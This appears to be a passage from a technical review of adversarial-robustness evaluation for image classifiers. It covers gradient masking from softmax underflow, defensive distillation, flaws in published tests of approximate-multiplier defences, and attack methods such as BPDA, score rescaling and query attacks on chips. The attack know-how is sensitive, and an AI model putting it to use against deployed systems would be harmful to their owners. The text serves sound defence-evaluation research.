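
∇ₓL = p_wrong · ∇ₓ(z_wrong − z_true).

The second factor points in the direction that closes the gap between the two scores fastest, which is what an attacker wants. The first factor, p_wrong, affects only the gradient's length. If the true class leads by 5, p_wrong is 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067. If it leads by 50, p_wrong is about 2 × 10⁻²².

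In exact arithmetic, a gradient value as small as 2 × 10⁻²² wouldn't hinder the L∞ versions of FGSM and PGD, because they use only the gradient's sign, not its size. On a computer, however, rounding can spoil the gradient in two ways.

Rounding first affects the true class. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the gap exceeds about 17, p_true rounds to exactly 1, and p_true − 1 becomes 0. p_wrong isn't lost, because the format can store numbers as small as 10⁻⁴⁵. The calculated gradient therefore includes the wrong class's score but omits the true class's. Suppose that brightening a pixel slightly would raise the wrong class's score by 1 and the true class's by 3 (in some small unit). An attacker should darken the pixel, which narrows the gap by 2. But the calculated gradient has the wrong sign, so an attacker who follows it, or uses only its sign, will brighten the pixel and widen the gap.

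At much larger gaps, p_wrong also becomes 0, at about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. The gradient can reach zero at a smaller gap, because the computer multiplies p_wrong by other factors that may also be small. When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the attack takes no step.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies rounding and underflow as key reasons why attacks based on cross-entropy overestimate robustness. The proposed remedy is to divide all the scores by the current gap between the top two and multiply them by a suitable constant before computing the loss.

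Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the defence's gradient was zero, so PGD was largely ineffective. When they divided the network's scores by 10, 100 and 1,000, which cannot change any label, PGD estimated its robustness much more accurately. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) likewise found that rescaling a network's scores by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 clearly changed its accuracy under PGD.

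Croce and Hein also designed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified image it is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the top and bottom by 10 and leaves the ratio as it was. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) avoids the problem by using the gradients of differences between scores and no softmax at all. Such methods are useful for testing approximate networks because they remove the softmax as a possible cause of failure. They don't repair a gradient that the multiplier has shattered.

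### The precedent of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation looked strong for just this reason. It uses a softmax with an extra setting called the temperature, T, which *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) defines by

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The defender trains a network at a high softmax temperature, such as T = 100, then uses its softmax outputs as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature. The second network learns to produce scores about 100 times as large as usual to make up for the division by T. When this network goes into use, the defender sets T back to 1, so the large scores go into the softmax without being scaled down.

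Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect on MNIST. The absolute values of a network's scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. They then modified an existing attack that changes a few pixels at a time, dividing the scores by T before the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack made the distilled network give a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary network because the attack was adapted to distillation, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

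Carlini and Wagner's better-known paper explains in more detail why the older attacks failed. They found that in most cases the gradient was so small that it became exactly 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. Their own attacks avoided this problem by using the scores before the softmax.

Distillation may have had some real effect, because the average L2 change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. These are upper bounds on the robust radius, so they don't prove that it grew, and Carlini and Wagner judged that the defence had added almost no value. They also found that dividing the scores by T did not make FGSM work, and they could not explain why. Restoring a gradient doesn't guarantee that a weak attack will start to work, so if the attack still fails after one such repair, that is poor evidence that the network is robust.

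### What happens when approximate layers are stacked

In *Defending with Errors*, Guesmi and colleagues ran PGD on networks with different combinations of approximate convolution and fully connected layers and plotted the gradient with respect to the image. Stacking approximate layers made the gradient vanish in some cases and brought a significant number of its entries close to zero in others. They explain that PGD multiplies its step by the sign of the gradient, so when the gradient is zero, the attack takes no step and can't create an effective adversarial example.

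PGD would change a pixel by a full step even if its gradient entry were 10⁻³⁰, because the entry still has a sign. The explanation therefore works only if rounding reduced the entries to exactly zero or made their signs unreliable.

The large scores that broke older attacks on distilled networks could also make the gradient vanish here. If each approximate layer makes its responses about 1.33 times as large, the increases multiply from layer to layer. In their white-box tests on photographs, Guesmi and colleagues kept the first layer exact, which leaves seven approximate layers in AlexNet and ten in VGG-11. Ignoring bias terms, the scores would grow by a factor of about 7 in AlexNet and 17 in VGG-11, so a gap of 10 between the top two scores would become roughly 74 or 173. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of 74 is enough to remove the true class's term from the gradient, and a gap of 173 would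 reduce the whole gradient to zero. This estimate is crude, because Ax-FPM does more than rescale and these tests used its bfloat16 version, but it shows that the softmax alone could make the gradient vanish.

In the first LeNet-5 experiments, by contrast, the wrong-class probability would have been far too large for softmax rounding to matter. The exact network's gap was about 2.2 or less on most digits, and the two approximate convolution layers would raise it only to about 4, which leaves a wrong-class probability of 0.018. If a hidden gradient explains why attackers needed bigger changes on that network, jumps in the multiplier's output are much more likely to have hidden it than the softmax.

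Where a gradient vanished also depends on how the simulation computed it. If the simulation worked like *ApproxTrain*, which applies the derivative rule for exact multiplication but multiplies approximately, Ax-FPM would have enlarged nearly every product in the backward pass too. The gradient would then tend to grow on its way back to the image, so a vanishing gradient would probably have already been tiny at the softmax. If the simulation instead used the slope of the approximate multiplier itself, the gradient could have vanished inside the layers.

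A single backward pass would settle this for any image by showing the values of pᵢ − tᵢ at the output and the size of the gradient at each layer. If the values are already near zero at the output, the softmax is probably the cause, and dividing the scores by a constant should make the attack work again. If the values are normal at the output and the gradient shrinks layer by layer, the multiplier or the rule chosen for it is the more likely cause, and the attacker needs a better rule.

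### Telling a hidden gradient from a flat function

A vanished gradient explains why an attack failed, but it says nothing about the robust radius, which depends only on the labels the network gives to nearby inputs. Goodfellow gives a clear example. Take a network g that is easy to fool, and put a staircase in front of it that rounds every pixel up to one of 255 levels:

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255,

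where ceil rounds up to a whole number. An ordinary 8-bit image passes through h unchanged. Any adversarial example for g that someone has saved as an 8-bit image therefore fools the new network too, with exactly the same change. But h is flat almost everywhere, so the new network's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Goodfellow was criticising CLEVER, which estimates the robust radius from gradients at randomly chosen points near an image. CLEVER would rate the new network as highly robust. *On Extensions of CLEVER* replies that the method uses the scores before the softmax and samples many points, so saturated outputs and small flat patches shouldn't mislead it. The paper accepts that a staircase remains a concern and deals with it separately.

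A small gradient can also be a sign of genuine robustness. If a network's scores hardly change anywhere near an image, no small change to the image can alter its label. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) trains networks to have small input gradients as a defence. Defensive approximation might, in principle, also flatten the function around each image.

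The condition for this is simple to state. Suppose that the margin m changes continuously within a distance R of the image x, and that it never falls by more than K per unit of distance anywhere in that region. Then

r(x) ≥ min(R, m(x) / K).

For instance, with a margin of 6 and a K of 2, the robust radius is at least 3, as long as R is at least 3.

The gradient at the image gives the slope at a single point, but K has to hold throughout the region. Goodfellow's staircase has a slope of zero at nearly every point and still gives no guarantee, because the guarantee requires continuity and the staircase has jumps. Large scores can also shrink the gradient of the loss without enlarging the radius, so a small gradient of the margin is better evidence of flatness than a small gradient of the loss.

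Measuring the margin along a line between two images can show, without computing a gradient, whether the function is flat around an input or its gradient is merely hidden. The approximate LeNet-5 still distinguishes a 3 from an 8, so its margin must fall somewhere on the straight line between them. One would start from the 3, move along the line in small steps and record the margin at each step. If the function is flat around the 3, the margin will stay about the same for some distance and then drop. If the gradient is merely hidden, the margin will start to fall early, perhaps in jumps, even though the reported gradient is zero. If the gradient of the margin is zero at every point on a line along which the label changes, it must be failing to capture the changes in the margin, because a continuous function whose slope is always zero is constant.

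The line from a 3 to an 8 probably isn't the shortest path to the decision boundary, though, so a better test would also use directions that an attack has found on the exact network. If the approximate network's margin shrinks by the same fraction as the exact network's over the same distance, the function isn't flat there. If the margin barely changes, the boundary may still be close in another direction.

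## Signs of hidden gradients in the published white-box tests

Measuring margins along a line would require new runs of a very slow simulation, but published results can already show that an attack has failed. Athalye and colleagues list four patterns that shouldn't appear if the attacks on a defence are working. Every gradient-masking defence they knew of showed at least one, though they accept that the list may be incomplete.

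### Four warning signs

One warning sign is that a one-step attack, such as FGSM, does better than an iterative one, such as PGD. Under the same perturbation limit, PGD can reach any image that FGSM can, and it recomputes the gradient at each step, so it should cause at least as many misclassifications. If it causes fewer, it has probably become stuck, possibly because of a hidden gradient or a badly chosen step size. This comparison is valid only when both attacks are computed on the network being tested. In a transfer test, FGSM can do better even without a hidden gradient, because PGD's more finely tuned perturbations may work only on the network they were computed on.

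Black-box attacks that beat white-box ones are also suspicious. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can, so extra knowledge can't make the best attack weaker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends comparing the attacks image by image, since averages can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. But gradient-free attacks can fail too, as they often do against networks that behave randomly, and then this sign won't appear even if the gradient is useless.

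An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If it succeeds less than 100% of the time, it is missing adversarial examples that exist. The success rate should also never fall as the limit is raised, because a higher limit still allows every smaller change. But reaching 100% at a very high limit is little reassurance, because the attack may still do badly at the low limits that matter.

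Finally, random search may find adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. Finding one this way is strong evidence of hidden gradients. Finding none is only weak evidence against them, because the many small changes in a random perturbation mostly cancel in their effect on the network's scores.

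The 2019 guide describes its own checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns that completely ineffective defences could probably pass it. The presence of a warning sign is therefore much better evidence of hidden gradients than its absence is of a genuine defence.

In *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang, Hu and Min (2025) tested a training method for networks whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. They reported that it passed five checks based on the list by Athalye and colleagues. For the random-search check, they noted that FGSM and PGD still fooled the network, but they didn't report a random search. This doesn't replace a random search, because a gradient attack can succeed on many images and still miss adversarial examples for others.

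### Checking the attack while it runs

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six tests, each with a remedy, for problems in the attack's own calculations.

| Problem | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a substitute gradient |
| Erratic loss | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over nearby points |
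| Lost success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Poor stand-in | The image fools the network used for the attack but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Dead end | An attack with no size limit fails | Change the loss |

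At least one of these tests flagged a problem for each of seven defences, whose published robust accuracy ranged from 32% to 95%. After the remedies, none had a robust accuracy above 9%. Two evaluations without hidden gradients triggered no warnings.

The test with no size limit also flagged six published models that were supposed to be robust. The unlimited attack failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues reasonably conclude that these evaluations are unreliable, but that doesn't mean the defences are worthless. Their test flags a model if the attack fails on even one image, and its result can't be used to predict how far robust accuracy would fall under a better attack.

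Another check compares the gradient that the software reports with a slope measured by running the network. One picks a direction v, moves a small distance η each way, and calculates

(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η,

where L is the loss. This finite difference should match the slope that the gradient predicts in that direction.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, use this check to argue that their defence, which puts a randomly chosen filter in front of a classifier, doesn't hide gradients. For each image, they tried ten random directions of length 1 and three values of η from 0.01 to 0.0001. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008. Amira Guesmi is also the lead author of the papers on defensive approximation.

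This sounds small, but the slopes should be tiny as well. In d dimensions, the slope in a random direction is typically the gradient's length divided by √d. The median gradient length was 1.67, and a standard 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a typical slope would be about

1.67 / √150,528 = 0.0043.

The mismatch is therefore about as large as the slope being checked, so even a badly wrong gradient could pass. A test along the gradient direction would be far more sensitive, because the slope there should be about 1.67.

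The main tests in the same paper averaged the gradient over 5 random runs of the defence at each attack step. Another experiment used 20 runs, and robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 fell from 57.62% to 38.57%. The attack with 5 runs had evidently missed adversarial examples for many images.

With an approximate multiplier, η would also have to be large enough to span the steps in the multiplier's output.

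### DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on the approximate LeNet-5

In the first white-box test, Guesmi and colleagues directly attacked the approximate LeNet-5, whose convolution layers used the 32-bit Ax-FPM multiplier. Simulating the multiplier was so slow that one adversarial example took five to six days, so they used only DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, on a limited number of randomly chosen test digits.

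Both attacks eventually fooled the approximate network, so the result to compare is how much each had to change the input. DeepFool needed an average of 5.12 more in L2 distance than on the exact network, and Carlini–Wagner needed 1.23 more. Guesmi and colleagues take both figures as confirmation that the approximate network is more robust.

The gap between the figures points to a problem with DeepFool. Each attack gives an upper bound on the same robust radius, so only the smaller bound counts. Write C for the average change that Carlini–Wagner needed on the exact network and r for that network's true average radius. On the approximate network, Carlini–Wagner succeeded with an average change of C + 1.23, so the average radius there can't be larger than that. If both attacks used the same images, the true increase in the radius is at most

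1.23 + (C − r).

The term in brackets is Carlini–Wagner's overshoot on the exact network, which should be small because the attack is good at finding close adversarial examples on ordinary networks. The radius therefore probably grew by at most slightly more than 1.23, if at all. Most of DeepFool's extra 5.12 would then come from its searching less well on the approximate network.

The paper's image-quality figures allow only rough estimates of the distances involved, because the estimates mix different kinds of average. For DeepFool, the signal-to-noise ratio was up to 7.8 decibels worse on the approximate network, which corresponds to about 6 times the mean squared error, or 2.45 times the L2 distance. If the increase of 5.12 multiplied the distance by 2.45, the distance rose from about 3.5 to 8.6. For Carlini–Wagner, the 4-decibel difference implies an increase from about 2.1 to 3.3. The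 paper's text attributes the sixfold increase in error to Carlini–Wagner and a threefold one to DeepFool, but the decibel figures suggest that they are swapped.

According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. DeepFool therefore had to change a digit almost as much as replacing it with a real image of another digit would to fool the approximate network. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it with changes less than half as large as DeepFool's.

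DeepFool is especially sensitive to a poor gradient because it uses the gradient's length as well as its direction. For two classes, its step has length

m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖,

where m is the margin. If the software reports a gradient half as long as it should be, the step is twice as long. Ax-FPM could have caused this just by enlarging the scores. If the network's output came from the approximate multiplier but its gradient came from exact multiplication, the margin would have grown while the gradient's length stayed much the same. DeepFool would then have overshot a boundary that hadn't moved. Guesmi and colleagues don't explain how they computed the gradient, so this is only a possibility.

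Carlini–Wagner takes many small steps and can recover from some bad ones, so its 1.23 is the best evidence in either paper that the radius really grew. But the search may have run out of time, which would leave the change larger than necessary and account for some of the 1.23. The later bfloat16 version of the approximate LeNet-5 took 57 seconds per image without parallel processing. If the 32-bit version was no faster, five and a half days allowed at most about 8,300 runs of the network, with no time left to compute gradients. Carlini and Wagner used up to 200,000 gradient steps per image when comparing design choices.

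A decision-based attack run directly on the approximate network would be a useful check, but neither paper reports one. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump results measure only transfer, so the papers provide no proper comparison between black-box and white-box attacks.

Such attacks are slow to simulate because they can need more than 100,000 queries per image. At 9 seconds per query, the time for the bfloat16 version with parallel processing, that would take over ten days. A faster option is to start the Boundary Attack from an adversarial example that Carlini–Wagner has already found on the approximate network. If the Boundary Attack can move that image closer to the original without restoring the correct label, Carlini–Wagner's change was larger than necessary. An attacker who owned the chip could run far more queries, because the real multiplier is faster than an exact one and only the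 simulation is slow.

### When FGSM beats PGD

The second set of white-box tests, in *Defending with Errors*, used the faster bfloat16 version of the multiplier and fixed L∞ budgets. Guesmi and colleagues attacked LeNet-5 on MNIST, AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and VGG-11 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used only images that the exact networks classified correctly. The table gives the accuracy they report for the approximate networks at the largest budgets they discuss.

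| Images | Budget | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 80% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 80% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 0.06 | not stated | 90% |

FGSM, the one-step attack, succeeded more often than PGD, the iterative one, on both datasets with results for both attacks. But the tests may have used few images. All the figures are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 images, in which case FGSM fooled only one more digit and two more photographs than PGD.

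Even a small sample can show that PGD missed a successful attack. If both attacks used the same images and budget, and FGSM fooled the model on more of them, then FGSM must have succeeded on at least one image where PGD failed, even though PGD was allowed to make the same change. The small sample only makes it hard to say how often this happens in general.

PGD may also have discarded some successful attacks. Guesmi and colleagues ran all 40 steps, even after PGD had fooled the network, to reach the highest possible confidence. This is sensible on an ordinary network, where further steps usually make the wrong answer more secure, but on a network whose scores jump, a later step could restore the correct label. Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in four widely used software libraries returned the final image even if an earlier one had worked. If Guesmi and colleagues used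 such a version, recording the label after every step would reveal any lost successes.

*Defending with Errors* describes some digits that the network classified correctly under attack "regardless of the noise budget" and explains that the gradient for these images was almost zero. Both papers correctly note that a white-box attacker with no limit on the noise can always succeed eventually, so the attacks on these images had stopped working. Their failure at small budgets is therefore no evidence of robustness.

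Attacks with less knowledge of the model may also have worked better than attacks with full access. In the transfer tests, PGD examples built on the exact AlexNet fooled an approximate AlexNet 31% of the time, while PGD with full access fooled one only 10% of the time. This comparison is weak because the transfer tests used the 32-bit multiplier, approximated different layers and may have had a larger budget.

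The photograph results are also surprisingly good compared with those of networks trained to resist attacks. Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. An ordinary network scored 0% and an adversarially trained one scored 48%. The approximate AlexNet had no such training, yet it apparently scored 90% at 0.06 (about 15/255), almost twice that budget. Using only images that the exact AlexNet got right raises the approximate network's score somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

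### Turning every digit grey

The MNIST result at a budget of 0.5 can't be right, and proving this requires no knowledge of the network. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. To change it to 0.5, an attacker has to move it by

|0.5 − xᵢ| ≤ 0.5.

A budget of 0.5 therefore allows the attacker to turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. The approximate network is deterministic, so it always gives this square the same label. If the label is 3, for example, the attack succeeds on every digit that isn't a 3. The network's robust accuracy can't be higher than the share of test images that belong to the class it chooses. On MNIST the most common digit makes up about 11% of the images, so

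robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 ≤ about 11%.

The exact limit depends on the mix of digits in the sample. The argument also relies on the budget being in the same units as the pixels, which the paper scales from 0 to 1.

PGD left the accuracy at 85%, at least 74 percentage points above this limit. Adversarial examples existed for at least about 89% of the images, but PGD found them for only 15% and FGSM for 20%. Replacing every image with the same grey square would have fooled the classifier more often than either attack did.

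The same kind of error appeared in the published evaluation of Sabre, a defence that processes images before they reach the classifier. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) points out that Sabre's reported accuracy was about 93% at a budget of 0.5 and that PGD was a weaker attack than FGSM. He gave GPT-4 the checklist from the 2019 guide and a screenshot of the paper, and it identified the 93% figure as impossible. The error came from a line of code that replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. With that line changed and PGD extended to 100 steps, Sabre's accuracy on MNIST fell to 0% at a budget of 0.3.

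The grey square proves that the attacks on defensive approximation failed at a budget of 0.5, but it can't show how robust the network is at smaller budgets. An attacker can turn two images into the same third image only if no pixel differs between them by more than twice the budget. With two digits, some pixels are usually almost white in one and black in the other, so making them identical requires a budget close to 0.5.

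Real robustness is possible below that level. Carlini notes that adversarial training can limit attacks on MNIST to an 11% success rate at a budget of 0.3. Rounding every pixel to black or white can also help, because a change of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the halfway point. When a later version of Sabre did this, Carlini's repaired attack fooled it only 21% of the time. A defence can therefore hide its gradient and still offer some protection.

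The approximate network might be like this, but the published accuracies at small budgets are poor evidence for it because they come from the same two attacks, which had no useful gradient for some of the images. The grey-square argument also doesn't apply to the photographs at 0.06. The evidence against those results is that FGSM beat PGD, gradients vanished and the accuracy was implausibly high.

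### What Guesmi and colleagues say about adaptive attacks

Guesmi and colleagues gave their white-box attacker full knowledge of the network and its defence, citing the 2019 guide in support. They also chose PGD settings meant to strengthen the attack, and published their code. The white-box attacks in the first paper needed larger changes, and the grey square is irrelevant to that result because it concerns L2 distance.

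However, full access only describes what an attacker may use. The guide also recommends designing the attack around the particular defence, which could mean using a smooth approximation of any part that has no useful derivative. Running standard attacks through the simulated multiplier doesn't adapt them to the defence.

In *Defending with Errors*, Guesmi and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They write that the main difficulty for an adaptive attack is modelling how the approximation affects the gradient, but they believe a surrogate function could do this. They suggest adding random errors to the hardware as a possible response.

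Carlini–Wagner with such a surrogate would be the most useful attack to run on the approximate LeNet-5. If the extra distance of 1.23 shrank to almost nothing, a bad gradient would explain most of the original result. If it stayed near 1.23 after a much longer search, the evidence for a larger robust radius would be considerably stronger.

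## Attacks that replace the missing gradient, and their results on low-precision networks

An attacker who can't use a network's own gradient can use the gradient of a similar but smoother function. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forward, then computes the gradient with respect to the pixels using a smooth approximation of the part that has no useful derivative. In the simplest case, a defence cleans up each image x with a function g before classifying it, and g(x) is close to x. The attacker then treats g as the identity function in the backward pass, so its derivative is 1.

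For a network with an approximate multiplier, one step of the attack would look like this:

1. Run the image through the approximate network, recording each layer's inputs and the final scores.
2. Calculate the loss from those scores.
3. Work backwards with ordinary multiplication, as if the derivative of each approximate product M(w, x) with respect to x were simply w.
4. Move the image in the resulting direction, bring it back within the budget, and save it if the approximate network now gets it wrong.

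A transfer attack from the exact network is equivalent to using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues tried this on other defences and found it many times less effective than BPDA, or completely ineffective. BPDA uses the approximate network's own label to determine when the attack has succeeded, so moving the decision boundary alone gives little protection. The low transfer rates for Ax-FPM are therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist BPDA.

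Only the forward pass needs the approximate multiplier. The bfloat16 version of the approximate LeNet-5 takes 9 seconds per image, so 100 steps of PGD would take about 15 minutes. Guesmi and colleagues needed days when they simulated the 32-bit multiplier in both the forward and backward passes.

Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on defensive approximation. *DNNShield* comes closest. It tested high-confidence adversarial examples, and approximation corrected fewer than 20% of them. But it used seven 8-bit multipliers instead of Ax-FPM, and raising an example's confidence does not adapt the attack to the multiplier. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* may have used BPDA without calling it that. Its software, AdaPT, uses the exact multiplier's derivative on the backward pass, so any attack run through the simulated approximate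 network would have been a BPDA attack. That would be consistent with its results, which show no clear benefit from approximation.

### How accurate the stand-in has to be

The stand-in only has to point roughly the right way. Let gᵢ be the true effect of pixel i on the loss, measured over a step large enough to span the multiplier's jumps. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the stand-in's sign, the loss rises by approximately

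ε · (Σ |gᵢ| over pixels with the right sign − Σ |gᵢ| over pixels with the wrong sign).

If the pixels with the right sign account for 75% of the gradient's total absolute value, the attacker gets half the rise in loss that a perfect gradient would give. Taking more steps can make up some of the shortfall, but a mediocre substitute gradient tends to produce larger changes to the image than necessary.

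Ax-FPM's products have a mean relative error of 33% and always have the right sign, but the attacker needs their slopes, which these figures don't describe. If Ax-FPM made every product exactly a third too large, the exact derivative would have the right direction and only the wrong length. The direction can also be wrong when the error varies with the input. Suppose the error ranges from 0 to 66%, which could also average 33%. Multiplying an input of 0.5 with an error of 66% gives the same product as multiplying 0.83 exactly. If the input rises to 0.8, where the error happens to be 0, the approximate product falls slightly, although the exact one rises by 60%.

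A more favourable possibility is that each weight has its own error, which stays the same whatever the input. Let the errors have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and be unrelated to the weights. Over many weights, the angle θ between the exact derivative and the true slope is then given by

cos θ ≈ (1 + μ) / √((1 + μ)² + σ²).

With μ = 0.33 and σ = 0.5 (a guess, because the published figures don't include the spread), the cosine is 0.94 and the angle is 21°. The cosines roughly multiply over several layers, so two approximate layers, as in the first LeNet-5 tests, would give about 29°, and the ten in VGG-11 would give about 59°. Even at 59°, following the stand-in raises the loss about half as fast as following the true slope.

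Ax-FPM is probably somewhere between these cases. A pixel near the centre of a digit enters 25 products for each filter, or 150 with the six filters of a standard LeNet-5, so some of the jumps should cancel. They will not cancel completely, because they happen when the pixel's own bits change, which is at the same brightness in all 150 products. However, the approximate network classifies ordinary digits almost as well as the exact one, so its scores must largely follow the exact network's over the distance from one digit to another. It is not known how well they do so over the shorter distances that matter to an attacker.

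A direct test would calculate the stand-in gradient for each image, move the image a moderate distance along the gradient and the same distance against it, and check whether the approximate network's loss is higher after the move along it. This would need just two runs per image, or half an hour for 100 digits. If the loss were higher for nearly all of them, the exact derivative would be a usable stand-in, but if it were higher for only about half, the attacker would need a better one.

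### Better slopes from work on retraining

An attacker could use the smoothed slopes that Meng and colleagues developed for retraining. They stored the slopes in a table with one entry for each pair of inputs, and also tried a much smaller table with one average slope for each weight value. They retrained two networks on CIFAR-10 for each of 14 multipliers. Average accuracy was 84.5% when retraining used the exact multiplier's derivative, 88.2% with the small table and 88.3% with the large one.

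The exact derivative was usually good enough on one of the two networks, a ResNet-18, where it came within a point of the large table for 9 of the 14 multipliers. But on ImageNet with vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, the small table improved accuracy by an average of 24 points over an existing retraining method. A failed BPDA attack with the exact derivative is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone has tried a better stand-in. Retraining is in one way a more demanding test than an attack, because the gradient has to be useful for thousands of images at once. But these multipliers are probably easier to imitate than Ax-FPM, whose designers wanted large errors.

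The large table is practical for the bfloat16 version of Ax-FPM because a bfloat16 mantissa has 7 stored bits, which gives only 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs of mantissas. Meng and colleagues' table for 7-bit integers has the same number of entries and takes up 32 kilobytes. A second table of the same size could hold the products and replace most of the slow circuit simulation. The attacker could then smooth the products over neighbouring inputs, or fit a line to the 128 products for each weight mantissa and use its slope as the gradient.

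A table for the 32-bit version would need about 70 trillion entries. But if the array contains only AMA5 adders, which copy their inputs, software could calculate each of the product's 48 bits with a single logical AND, without simulating the adders. The days of computing that limited the original tests may have been due more to the simulation method than to the multiplier.

### Querying the chip for labels

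A decision-based attack needs only labels, and a real device can supply them far faster than a simulation. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, timed image classifiers on three ordinary microcontroller boards. Fifty thousand queries took 3.4 hours on the slowest board and half an hour on the fastest, which was limited by the camera's 30 frames per second. The simulated approximate LeNet-5 would need more than five days for the same number of queries.

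An attack with 100,000 queries takes about an hour per image at the fastest board's speed, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the multiplier works. Athalye and colleagues argue more generally that a network isn't more robust just because finding its adversarial examples takes ten seconds instead of one.

But low-precision networks can also defeat query attacks. When a network rounds its inputs or intermediate values, a very small change to the input may not affect the output, so the attacker learns nothing from trying it. Query attacks often use such small changes, particularly near the end of a search. The larger the steps in the network's output, the larger the test changes need to be.

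### Thermometer encoding

Athalye and colleagues' best-known use of BPDA was against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, and a slightly larger one flips a digit, so the encoding is a step function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere.

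Its inventors knew this and designed an attack for the encoded inputs. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the network kept 50% accuracy under that attack, or 80% if they also trained it on the attack's adversarial examples. Examples transferred from another network lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 67%, which was a sign of trouble.

For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden step with a gradual ramp. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at half the budget and 0% at the full budget. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept it at about 50%. Adding the encoding had therefore made adversarial training less effective, apparently because the network had learned to resist a weak attack.

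BPDA worked less well against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The attack succeeded only 45% of the time on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist among the generator's own images, so even a perfect version of the defence would let them through. They attribute the remaining resistance to the defence's imperfect search for the closest image. An irregular multiplier could make BPDA less effective in a similar way.

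### Binarised networks

The closest parallel to the large scores in an approximate network is in binarised networks, where every weight is either −1 or 1 and sometimes the activations, the values passed between layers, are binary too. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa reported in 2018 that networks with low-precision weights resisted gradient attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found the same with ordinary PGD. They then looked for signs that the attack was failing, and found that extra steps didn't help it and that adversarial examples from a full-precision network worked better than direct attacks.

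They concluded that the gradient was vanishing, partly because the scores were so large that softmax gave the true class a probability close to 1. Like Croce and Hein, they multiplied all the scores by a constant β before calculating the loss. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | PGD | PGD, 20 random starts | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
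| ResNet-18, full precision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 27 | 18 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47 | 38 | 0 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78 | 59 | 0 |

Choosing β takes some care. One of their two methods measures how strongly the scores respond to the pixels and sets the average response to 1. It then makes sure that softmax gives the true class a probability of no more than 1 − ρ. If γ is the gap between the highest and lowest of d scores, this is guaranteed when

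β < ln((d − 1)(1 − ρ) / ρ) / γ.

Gupta and Ajanthan used ρ = 0.01, which for ten classes gives β < 6.8/γ. If Ax-FPM raised the gap γ in AlexNet to 74, an attacker would need a β below about 0.09. Gupta and Ajanthan's other method tries a range of β values for each image and picks the one at which the gradient is most sensitive to changes in the pixels.

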